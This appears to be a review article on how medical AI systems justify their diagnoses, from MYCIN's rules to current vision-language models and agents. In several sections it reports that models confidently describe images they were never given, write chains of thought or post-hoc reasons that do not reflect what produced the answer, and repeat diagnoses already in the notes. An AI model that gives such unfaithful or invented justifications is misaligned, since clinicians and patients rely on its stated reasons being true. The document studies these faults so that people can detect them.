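# AI justifications for medical diagnoses: how they are made, whether they are faithful, and what they do to clinicians' trust

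## What a diagnostic justification is and how systems produce one

A diagnostic justification is a set of reasons and evidence that an AI system gives a clinician to support a diagnosis for one patient. The reasons may come from the patient's record, an X-ray or other image, or published research, and they usually appear as a short written argument beside the diagnosis. Computer programs have offered similar justifications since the 1970s. The neural networks that later became dominant in medical AI could not do so at first. Most of the newest systems can because they write fluent text, but this has raised the question of whether the reasons they give are related to how they reached the diagnosis. That question hardly came up with the early programs.

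### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

Clinicians usually draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, and then look for facts that would move a condition up or down the list. *HeartAgent* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with sudden chest pain, breathlessness and heavy sweating, who may have a torn aorta, a clot in the lungs or a heart attack. These conditions look alike at first but need quite different treatment.

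In an invented case, a 70-year-old woman is breathless and has swollen ankles. Her record shows an earlier heart attack. On her chest X-ray, the heart is 16 cm wide and the chest is 29 cm wide, a ratio of about 0.55. Radiologists commonly treat a ratio above 0.5 as a sign of an enlarged heart. Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, would explain all of these findings. But kidney disease can also cause swelling and breathlessness, and a lung condition alone could explain the breathlessness. Her clinician would ask more questions, order tests and revise the list of possible diagnoses.

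An ordinary radiology report leaves out most of the hypotheses and deliberation that radiologists voice when they think aloud. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries as they talked through chest X-rays and traced with the cursor the areas they were looking at. A typical recording was 117 words long and took about five minutes. When the patient's history was available, the readers mentioned it 55% of the time. They hedged in 84% of recordings when the image was poor and in 44% when it was good.

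### The kinds of system involved

An image classifier assigns an image a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "enlarged heart" or "collapsed lung". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable settings called weights. A training program adjusts the weights over many labeled examples until the outputs match the labels. A language model is a neural network trained to generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. A vision-language model also takes images as input.

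Developers can extend such models in several ways. With retrieval, a search program finds passages, records or similar cases and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use, for example, a guideline that was not in its training data. Chain-of-thought is step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. An agent is a language model that works in several steps and calls tools such as search engines or image classifiers, using each result in the next step. The survey *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) lists the tasks an agent must perform to make a diagnosis, which are close to a clinician's own routine and include choosing tests, revising hypotheses and ranking the candidate diagnoses with a rationale.

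### MYCIN and the rules it printed

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN, a program to identify the organisms causing infections and advise on drugs. Experts supplied its medical knowledge as if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of its conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces the rule that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

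When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was applying, including which conditions were already met and which one was still open. A second WHY showed the goal that rule served, and further WHYs continued up the chain. HOW showed the rules or answers behind a conclusion. When one user asked how the program had established that an organism was gram-negative, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the user had answered.

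The feature started as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, one developer added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group then realized that an English version would be useful to physicians. The group later surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

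MYCIN displayed the same rules it ran, so physicians could trust that a displayed rule was the one the program had used. The displays offered less as medical explanations, because a rule linked findings to a conclusion without including the reason for the link. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traced this gap to the rules themselves, which condensed deeper models of disease that the program did not contain. A physician who doubted a rule therefore could not get the medical reasoning behind it from the program.

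A neural network has no such rules to print. What it has learned is stored in its weights, of which a large language model has billions, and no single weight corresponds to a medical fact. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) calls these models black boxes because people do not understand how their inner workings lead to a prediction. Developers can still get reasons out of a network, but they have to train or attach something for the purpose, and those reasons come without MYCIN's guarantee.

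### Justifications and model explanations

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what the social sciences know about explanation, draws the distinction on which everything else here depends. A justification shows why a decision is good, and it need not describe how the decision came about. An account of what caused a model to give its output is a model explanation, whether or not those causes are good medical reasons. Clinicians also get findings reports and confidence scores from AI systems, and it is easy to take either for a justification. For the woman with swollen ankles the outputs might look like this:

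| Output | Example | What the clinician learns |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | "Heart failure is most likely: she is breathless, her ankles are swollen, she has had a heart attack and her heart is enlarged." | Why the diagnosis would be a good one |
| Model explanation | "Covering the heart on the X-ray lowered the score for heart failure from 0.80 to 0.35." | What moved the model |
| Findings report | "Heart 16 cm wide, chest 29 cm wide. The heart is enlarged." | What is in the image |
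| Confidence score | "Heart failure: 0.80." | How strongly the model favors the diagnosis |

A findings report may note a large heart, but someone still has to argue from that to heart failure. A confidence score gives no argument, and it doesn't indicate that the system had good reasons for its answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) blacked out the part of each X-ray that radiologists had marked as showing the finding. The systems were no more confident in the correct answers that depended on this region than in those that did not.

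Justification and model explanation can coincide, as they more or less did in MYCIN. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) accepts that they may coincide whenever the actual reasons for a decision are defensible. It also criticizes researchers for tailoring explanations to what people find intuitive, which makes the system look good without clarifying how it works. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, similarly warns that justifications can turn into persuasion.

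### A bad reason that the model used

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, so many of the X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" in training collections also show a tube. A classifier can therefore score well by detecting tubes.

There is good evidence that classifiers do this. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found an AUC of 0.85 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on X-rays without, and an earlier study found 0.94 and 0.77. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These gaps might only mean that treated cases are more obvious. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides a better test. It found that classifiers performed differently on men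 and women when drains occurred at their natural rates, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains.

Suppose such a classifier came with a faithful model explanation, "chest tube present". This is worthless as a justification, since the tube is there only because someone has already made the diagnosis. The patients who most need the software have a collapsed lung that everyone has missed, and no tube. But the clinician does learn that the system's advice on pneumothorax deserves little weight when the image shows a tube. She would not have learned this from a well-written paragraph about lung edges. Classifiers can also avoid relying on tubes. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that first located the lungs and then examined small patches of them. It did about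 equally well with and without tubes.

### Good reasons that the model never used

Suppose a vision-language model receives the 70-year-old woman's history and X-ray, and writes that she probably has heart failure, partly because her heart is enlarged. Her heart is enlarged, and this supports the diagnosis. But the model may have based the diagnosis on the history alone, and would have written the same sentence if the X-ray had been normal. The justification would then be medically sound but misrepresent how the model reached the diagnosis.

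A model can write a plausible justification for a diagnosis without seeing the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time, and their medical descriptions were biased toward disease. The team also trained a small text-only model on a set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading vision-language models, and it outperformed the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were comparable to the genuine ones and sometimes indistinguishable from them.

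Systems can also fail to use an X-ray that is attached. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight systems by replacing the X-ray with another patient's. One medical model answered "Yes" to every question, whatever image it received. Four did use the image, but when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, even these repeated their original answer in about half of the cases they had first answered correctly. Newer models have a related problem. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), from Harvard Medical School, paired real chest X-rays with synthetic photographs of patients. When the two did not match, three frontier models invented significant findings in the photograph in 45 to 57.5% of pairs, often findings that suited the X-ray. When given the same photographs alone, they did so in 25 to 37.5% of cases.

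*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a hypothesis about the cause. Training rewards a model for predicting the right text. When the question gives away most of the answer, a model that ignores the image scores almost as well as one that uses it, and more data of the same kind will not change this. The training data also never include missing or mismatched images, so the model has no chance to learn to flag them. At test time, it fills in a likely image from the question. Most medical images that people collect show something noteworthy, so the likely image shows disease.

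*OpenMedReason* (2026), by contrast, found evidence that models do use the image. When it replaced the images in a medical test with blanks, accuracy dropped by roughly 25% for all five models, and scores for the quality of the written reasoning dropped by 30 to 51%. The image therefore contributed more to the reasons than to the answers. This conflicts with *Mirage* less than it seems to, because the graders in *OpenMedReason* had checklists for each case, whereas the reasoning in *Mirage* passed for genuine when read on its own, as a busy clinician is likely to read it.

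Such justifications lack faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasons match what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the reasons are to a reader. The chest-tube reason is faithful but implausible. In the imagined case, the enlarged heart is a plausible reason, but it isn't what produced the output.

### Four designs

How much room a system has for unfaithful reasons depends partly on where in the process the reasons arise.

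**Reasons from the same network as the diagnosis.** Spinks and Moens (2019), in *Justifying Diagnosis Decisions by Deep Neural Networks*, built an early system designed to justify its diagnoses. One network turns a chest X-ray into a list of numbers that represents a sentence, and a decoder turns the numbers into words. The first word is always the diagnosis, and the probabilities for that word also serve as a confidence score (for example, 70% cardiomegaly, or enlarged heart, and 30% normal). The decoder then completes the sentence, as in "cardiomegaly: heart size slightly elevated". The system also generates an artificial X-ray of how this patient might look with the nearest alternative diagnosis, so that a clinician can compare it with the real one.

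Three clinicians judged 300 X-rays, half with these justifications and half with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the regions that most influenced a model's output. On whether the evidence helped explain the diagnosis, they gave the new method 2.39 on a scale of 1 to 4 and the saliency maps 1.31. Spinks and Moens had expected saliency maps to do poorly because they show which pixels matter but not why. The clinicians agreed with the diagnosis about equally often under both methods (88% and 89% of the time). Although the diagnosis and the reasons share a source in this design, the decoder writes the reasons after the diagnosis and takes it into account. The ratings also measure how helpful the text seemed, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

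Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a conclusion. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes one such model, NV-Reason-CXR-3B. Its developers first trained it on examples of expert-style reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward it according to a checkable list of abnormalities. They say that the written steps "reveal why a conclusion was reached". This claim has some support, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can influence the answer. But the model could earn a reward for naming the right abnormalities even if it didn't name them for the reasons it wrote. Sharma and colleagues, who also train models to reason in steps, cite earlier work showing that chains of thought are often unfaithful.

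**Post-hoc reasons from a second model.** In this design, a classifier outputs a diagnosis, such as heart failure, and a separate language model uses that label and the patient's record to write a justification. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the diagnosis is fixed. Developers can conveniently add such a language model to any existing classifier. A saliency map is also post-hoc, but it is computed from the network's internal activity, whereas the language model receives only the label from the classifier. *Dear XAI Community* singles out such "explainers" for criticism. If the classifier had output pneumonia, the same language model could have searched the same record for supporting evidence, such as a cough. Of the four designs, this one gives the weakest grounds for thinking that the stated reasons produced the diagnosis, though they may still be medically sound.

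Agentic systems can assemble a justification from the outputs of the tools they use. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, in which a central language model directs more than 40 tools. The system gathers articles, guidelines and similar cases, forms hypotheses, and then searches for evidence that would confirm or refute each one. If it rejects them all, it collects more evidence. It produces a ranked list of diagnoses and links each step of its reasoning to the sources. Ten physicians checked the reasoning in 180 cases and agreed with 95.4% of it.

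That result is strong evidence that the material the agent cited was real and relevant, and the search log accurately records what the agent looked up, but neither shows how the agent used what it found. *EviDx* (2026), a test for diagnostic agents, therefore scores separately whether an agent retrieved the key evidence and whether it included that evidence in its final reasoning.

Real systems mix these designs. Before answering, HeartAgent, the cardiology system of Zhou and colleagues, sends images and heart tracings to specialized tools, looks up the five most similar past cases, and has several agents propose and narrow down diagnoses. After the reasons are complete, another agent searches textbooks and guidelines for passages that support them. A clinician who sees a textbook citation under a reason could easily, but mistakenly, think that the textbook led the system to the diagnosis.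 In a sample of 571 reasons from one version of the system, the agent found references for 412, and reviewers judged 381 of these correct.

### The argument for justifications

Why go to this trouble? In 1973 G. Anthony Gorry of MIT, whose group was working on a program for kidney failure, argued that a medical program had to show its steps and facts in terms a physician could understand, so that an expert could correct them. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* credits that essay with much of the push behind MYCIN's explanations, and adds that physicians answer for what they do and so must understand the advice they act on. Spelled out for a present-day system, the argument has four premises:

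1. The reasons given are the ones that produced the diagnosis.
2. The evidence is real and applies to this patient.
3. Clinicians can tell good reasons from bad ones.
4. They therefore rely on right advice more than on wrong advice, and care improves.

One premise can fail while others hold. A system that reports the chest tube as its reason satisfies the first two, but a clinician still has to notice that it is a bad reason. A system that mentions the woman's enlarged heart without having used her X-ray satisfies the second premise but not the first.

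The first premise matters even when the clinician can see for herself that the heart is enlarged and knows why that matters. She then has a good argument for heart failure, however the system produced its justification. But she probably also treats the system as a second reader of the X-ray and is somewhat reassured when it agrees with her. If the system based its diagnosis on the history alone, the X-ray had no second reader, and she has counted the same history twice.

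Under the third premise, clinicians must do more than spot false statements. One worked case in *HeartAgent* describes a 66-year-old woman with swelling, breathlessness and a slightly enlarged heart, much like the invented patient. The agents quoted "slight cardiac enlargement" in support of four different diagnoses. In the final ranking of six, the system agreed with the experts by putting systemic amyloidosis first, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the organs. It put heart failure last. The enlarged heart was real but did little to distinguish between the diagnoses. A clinician judging a justification has to ask whether each reason favors this diagnosis over the alternatives, and a list of true findings can make that harder to see.

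The last premise concerns reliance, which is whether clinicians follow the advice. A clinician can report great trust in a system without following its advice any more wisely. Evidence that a system helps is also not evidence that its reasons help. When two cardiologists worked together on 100 cases, they put the right diagnosis first 21.7 percentage points more often with HeartAgent than without it. But they saw its diagnoses, reasons and references all at once, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from the reasons.

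## Evidence from the patient's record

The second premise of the argument requires evidence that is real and applies to this patient. A swap test defines "applies to this patient". If her record is replaced with another patient's, any part of the justification that depends on facts specific to her should disappear. Parts that depend on facts the two patients share can stay.

Suppose the other patient is also a breathless 70-year-old woman with swollen ankles, but she has never had a heart attack and has had kidney disease for ten years. Here are a generic and a patient-specific sentence about the first woman, with invented notes and dates:

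| | Generic | Patient-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Heart failure is likely, since it often causes breathlessness and swollen ankles in older people." | "Heart failure is likely, since she had a heart attack in 2019 (cardiology letter, June 2019) and her ankles began to swell two weeks ago (family doctor's note, May 4)." |
| After the swap | Fits the other woman equally well | The heart attack has to go, and the date and source of the swelling have to change |

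A system can get a diagnosis right using very little of the patient's record. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test from 154,834 emergency visits that ended in hospital admission. They scored systems by F1, which combines the share of a system's diagnoses that are correct with the share of correct diagnoses it finds (1 is perfect). Copying the diagnoses of the most similar earlier patient scored only 0.13, so even similar patients often have different diagnoses. A small language model trained for the task scored 0.51, and it still scored 0.34 when it received only the patient's demographics and main complaint.

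Passing the swap test does not show how the system reached the diagnosis, because post-hoc reasons also draw on the record and so can pass.

### From the record to a sentence

A record may hold hundreds or thousands of notes, so a system first has to select some. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) selected recent discharge summaries, primary care notes and outpatient cardiology notes for patients with heart failure, which clinicians usually read for such patients. A language model extracted the items on a template, such as measurements of how well the heart pumps, and turned them into a summary with the source notes listed at the end. For the invented patient, this selection would include the cardiology letter about her heart attack but could miss a urine test in a note from a kidney clinic.

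The next step is to extract findings as standard terms, so that "SOB", "short of breath" and "dyspnea" count as one finding. DeepRare does this with symptoms before it searches for similar diseases. Conditions that a note implies without naming are harder to extract. *MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) contains 823 pairs of a hospital note and a condition from ICD-10, the international list of diagnosis codes, many of them chosen because earlier models had got them wrong. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, reached an F1 of 0.62. In one case, the patient's medicines suggested kidney failure, but GPT-5 rejected the diagnosis because the note didn't mention it. When instructed to consider implied conditions, GPT-5 found half of the conditions that were present, compared with a quarter without that instruction.

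A system also has to track whether a finding is present, when it occurred and whose it is. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) gives the example "patient denies chest pain, sister had MI [heart attack] at 45". A search for either condition would find this sentence, although the patient has had neither. Stinard's system labels every extracted fact as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, family history or historical, and passes the label to the language model with the fact. The labels alone did not improve overall accuracy. When the system also used them according to the question, for example by leaving out resolved conditions when asked about the patient's current state, its accuracy was 8.8 percentage points higher than that of ordinary retrieval. The size of that gain is uncertain, because an audit found defects in 56% of the automatically generated reference answers.

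Dates cause at least as much trouble. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that builds timelines from mental health notes. Human reviewers found at least one timing error in 50 of 52 notes. A language model used as an automatic judge found almost as many errors in total (602, against the reviewers' 608), but it missed 169 of the 175 cases in which the system gave a fact too specific a time, mostly for medicines taken before admission.

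Finally, the system links each sentence to a passage in the record. Verma and colleagues had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients, sometimes with the summary and sometimes with the record alone. Accuracy was 87% with the summary and 88% without, and the time saved was not statistically significant. When physicians had the summary, they relied on it alone for 70% of the questions. They valued the references, but one suggestion was to show the source when the reader hovers over a reference, to save scrolling to the bottom each time. Making sources easier to check also matters for safety, because the links can't protect patients if clinicians rarely open them.

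### Checking the draft against the record

Mistakes at any of these steps can end up in the justification. For the woman with swollen ankles, typical errors might look like this:

| Error | What the record contains | What the justification contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | Nothing about breathlessness at night | "She wakes at night short of breath." |
| Old finding as current | "Crackles in both lungs", June 2019 | "She has crackles in both lungs." |
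| Lost negation | "Denies chest pain" | "She reports chest pain." |
| Contrary finding left out | Heavy protein in the urine last week, which suggests kidney disease | No mention of the urine test |

All of these except the last leave a false statement that someone can check. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automates the check. It splits a text into short statements and retrieves up to 50 related facts from the patient's notes for each one. A language model then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, a generated summary stated that a patient had been intubated because of worsening septic shock. The patient had been intubated and did have septic shock, but according to the notes, the doctors had intubated the patient for a procedure. Only the stated reason was false, but an error of this kind is a problem in a justification,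 which is meant to give reasons.

The team tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians had labeled each statement. On text written by a language model, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of whole sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. This is a good result, but most of the statements were true and easy to agree on. Where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. The consensus is therefore least reliable for false statements, which are the most important ones for a checker to find.

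Negations and uncertain findings need particular care because models can misread them. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) found that models still occasionally reversed the meaning of phrases like "no evidence of". In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, a heart scan report noted that a heart attack could not be ruled out but was less likely than another condition. GPT-5 took this as evidence of an old heart attack. A justification for a diagnosis of heart failure could easily rest on such a mistake.

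*VERGE* (2026), a system for extracting the symptoms of bowel cancer, accepts a claim that a symptom is present only if it finds text that supports the claim, but accepts a claim that a symptom is absent unless it finds text affirming the symptom.

VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, so it will pass a statement that repeats a mistake in the record. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) partly addresses this with a system that works out which date each note refers to, then compares the note with the record's structured tables. This can expose a note that conflicts with the tables, but not a mistake that appears in both.

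### Why omissions are harder to find

Omissions are harder to detect than invented findings, because the checker has to read the whole record and decide which facts the justification should have included. An invented finding appears in the justification, so the checker can look for it in the record.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared how well language models detect omissions and how well they detect added or altered facts in notes from medical consultations. They used 500 pairs of notes that differed by one fact, which the researchers had removed, added or altered. Language models scored the notes against the transcript, using eight different judge designs. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when one had been removed, where guessing would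 give 50%. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among judges did not solve the problem.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, instead of asking directly what was missing. The better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it falsely flagged 6% of the complete notes. A health record is also usually much longer than the transcript of one consultation.

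In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians list the facts a summary should include, and several language models vote on whether each one is there. Their votes agreed closely with those of a seven-physician panel, but clinicians can't write a list for every patient. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which note sentences clinicians would include in their own summaries. For a new patient, the system picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences and reports those that the generated summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. Of these suggestions, 56% were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician, and 28% according to both. In 24 of the 25 summaries, the system found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. The clinicians did not search the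 full records, so it is unknown how many omissions the system missed.

Omissions are also common. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, blinded clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries and rated the AI versions less complete but about equally correct. However, *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) found that AI summaries were at least as complete as physicians' but contained more invented content.

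A justification has to meet a stricter standard than a summary. Its most important omission is often a finding that favors a different diagnosis, and clinicians may not have routinely included such findings in their old summaries. MED-OMIT, an earlier method that Lin and colleagues describe, comes closer to what a justification needs because it weights each missing fact by how much it changes a simulated differential diagnosis. For the invented patient, the urine test would get a high weight because it moves kidney disease up the list, while a missing note about an old wrist fracture would get almost none.

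### Diagnoses already in the notes

The patient's record often already contains the diagnosis the system is asked to make. Suppose an emergency doctor types "probable heart failure" an hour before the system runs. The system then outputs heart failure and gives the patient's swollen ankles and old heart attack as reasons. This looks like a second opinion to the next clinician, but the system may have repeated the first doctor's guess and added reasons for it.

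Li and colleagues found that 43% of the diagnoses supported by the admission record were stated in it word for word. Models without special training found 37 to 65% of these stated diagnoses, but only 3 to 31% of the unstated ones, which they had to infer. A clinician working from the same kind of record found 45% of the stated diagnoses and 48% of the unstated ones. The unstated diagnoses were evidently not much harder for a person, so the models probably got much of their score by copying.

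The copied diagnosis may also be wrong. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, made pairs of records that differed only in one added suspected diagnosis. The main model they tested carried the suspicion into its summary in about 25% of pairs when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16% when it rarely does. The model nearly always still described the diagnosis as a possibility, and standard quality scores did not reflect the change. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the pairs thought that only 14 of the added suspicions were unsupported, but 7 of those 14 had reached the summary. VeriFact would probably pass these suspicions because they do appear in the notes.

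To test whether a system can infer a diagnosis, researchers use staged disclosure, in which they release the case in steps and hold back whatever would give the answer away. *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the history, examination and routine blood tests, then shows the images one at a time, and reveals decisive results such as a genetic test only at the end. On 24 published cases, two smaller models from 2025 scored above 4 out of 5 for coherence but only about 3 for factual accuracy. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the system under test has to request each finding. A second language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases only what a clinician could have learned from that question or test.

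Developers also remove the name of the diagnosis from the text. *VeriDx* (2026) describes such a check on the opening description of each case. *STAGE-Med* (2026) reports that after a similar step, a simulated patient revealed the diagnosis 1.6% of the time, down from 2.8%. In the remaining cases, the finding was itself the diagnosis, such as a broken rib.

Removing the names of diagnoses from a case description is not enough to hide the answer if the writer knew it. A doctor who knows that the patient had a bleeding gut will mention the black stools and leave out the sore knee. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients. From the information recorded on arrival and the patient's earlier history, the models chose the right diagnosis out of 50 options 25% of the time.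 They reached 40% with the kind of summary that many tests use, and 45% with the history in the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay. Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered all of these scores slightly but left the gaps between them unchanged.

Some of the gap may be legitimate, because the arrival data did not include the history a doctor would take at the bedside. But the problem probably also affects staged tests built from published case reports, since their opening histories also come from authors who knew the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from what clinicians documented when the patient arrived, or at least reporting a score on that information next to the main result.

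## Evidence from medical images

To check a claim about the record, a clinician can look up the sentence it came from. An X-ray contains no sentences, so a system that cites one has to mark a place in the picture, name or measure something there, or show another picture for comparison. The enlarged heart of the 70-year-old woman could appear in a justification in at least six forms:

| Evidence | What the clinician might see | What it leaves out |
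|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A bright patch over the heart | What it was about the heart that mattered |
| Similar past cases | Five X-rays of other patients with large hearts | Whether she has the same disease as they did |
| Named feature with a marked region | "Enlarged", with a box around the heart | How large the heart is |
| Written finding | "The heart is enlarged." | Where to look, and how large the heart is |
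| Image of the nearest alternative diagnosis | Her X-ray redrawn with a heart of normal size | Every other alternative |
| Measurement | 16 cm ÷ 29 cm = 0.55 | Whether the ratio reflects the true size of her heart |

### Saliency maps

The simplest way to make a saliency map is to cover one part of the image, record how much the model's score changes, and repeat across the whole image. If covering the woman's heart sharply lowered the score for heart failure, the map would highlight her heart. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* applied this method to a lung cancer detector, but only for 20 images, because the network has to run again for every part covered.

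Grad-CAM, a faster method, uses the network's internal activity. By its last layers, a typical image classifier has reduced the X-ray to a stack of small grids, each showing where one learned visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a finding depends on each pattern, adds up the grids with those weights and keeps the positive values. The map is coarse. In one classifier tested in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), each grid had 10 by 10 cells, so one cell covered a tenth of the image's width.

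The team trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For 57.5% of 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of one classifier's map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. The figure for the other classifier was 38.1%. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the area 88.8% of the time. Results varied greatly by finding. The better classifier's map located 96% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital, but only 5% of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi.

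Even a map that highlights the right place doesn't show why the network made its diagnosis. For the woman with swollen ankles, the bright patch would probably lie over her heart, and it would look much the same whether the network had responded to the heart's width, its shape or a pacemaker in front of it.

A sensible-looking map also does not mean that the finding is correct. Between 47% and 66% of reported findings were false, depending on the classifier and the site. Chapagai and colleagues measured how much of each map's brightness fell on the chest. In the better classifier, maps for false findings were about as concentrated there as maps for true ones. In Hanoi, 57% of this classifier's reported findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with maps most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50%. At the training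 hospital, selecting by the maps slightly increased the share of false findings.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. In classifiers of this design, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the cells of the map add up as follows:

sum of all cells = number of cells × (score − a constant)

The map shows how much each part of the image contributes to the classifier's score, so it can't serve as an independent check on that score. When a classifier is confident but wrong, some part of the image, usually in the chest, has strongly raised its score for the finding. The study's measure was crude, however, because a bright patch on the wrong lung would still count as being on the chest. A radiologist might notice that error, but no radiologists took part in the test.

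### Similar past cases

In similar-case retrieval, a network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. A search program then finds the archived images whose embeddings are closest to the new patient's. The clinician can compare these earlier patients' X-rays with the new one, perhaps alongside those patients' eventual diagnoses.

It is hard to define what makes two medical images similar. Two X-rays may match because the patients have the same build or stood in the same position. Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, point out that most systems look for the most similar image, which may not be the closest in disease or severity. *CheXtriev* (2026) describes a system that compares X-rays by anatomical region, as radiologists do, and highlights the regions behind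 each match. Even radiologists disagree about similarity. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, a study of chest CT scans, one radiologist rated 76% of the retrieved scans as highly similar and the other 53%.

The past diagnosis also has to be right. According to *Mind the gap*, a review of radiology systems that retrieve similar past cases, each retrieved case needs a reliable diagnosis, ideally one confirmed by a tissue sample, a genetic test or a similar standard, and documented follow-up. Otherwise even a very similar case can mislead. A label taken only from an old radiology report gives the clinician another radiologist's unconfirmed opinion about a different patient.

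For the invented patient, the five closest X-rays might all show large hearts, and three of those patients might have had heart failure. This would be weak evidence that she has heart failure, because the matches depend on heart size and several diseases can enlarge the heart. The evidence would be stronger if the system also matched on her history. Some evidence suggests that past cases help inexperienced readers. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists*, trainees' accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6%, although the difference was not statistically significant.

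### Named features

Dermatologists often judge a mole by the ABCD rule, which covers asymmetry, border, color and differential structure (finer patterns within the mole). Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, built a system that computes the first three from a photograph. It outlines the mole, then calculates:

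- asymmetry, as the average difference between each point of the mole and its mirror image
- border irregularity, as the average curvature of the outline
- color variation, as the spread of hue, saturation and brightness inside the outline.

A language model turns the results into a report. One sample report lists an asymmetry of 11.69 as severe and a hue variation of 1.02 as minimal, and states that the low hue variation does not exclude melanoma. Unlike a saliency map, the report describes what is suspicious about the mole. A dermatologist can look at the mole and disagree, although 11.69 means little to her without a reference range.

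The same report lists ulceration and "satellite lesions", which it describes as a possible sign of spread. The system picked these from a fixed list of phrases, using a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image, and did not measure them. Only the measured features come with a calculation that someone could repeat, but a reader could easily give both kinds of evidence equal weight.

The features also affect the diagnosis only indirectly. The team trained part of the network to place each photograph's embedding close to the one for its measured features, then trained a classifier on the photographs' embeddings. This ties the diagnosis to the features more closely than a post-hoc report would, but the classifier can still use other information in the photograph. Tying them together may have lowered accuracy slightly, since the same type of network scored 94.3% before this step and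 92.8% after it.

Three dermatologists each read five reports on individual moles and one on the system as a whole. Their ratings averaged 4.6 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.0 for clinical usefulness. The scores show that the dermatologists liked the format, but there were too few reports to tell how often the listed features are present.

### An image of the nearest alternative diagnosis

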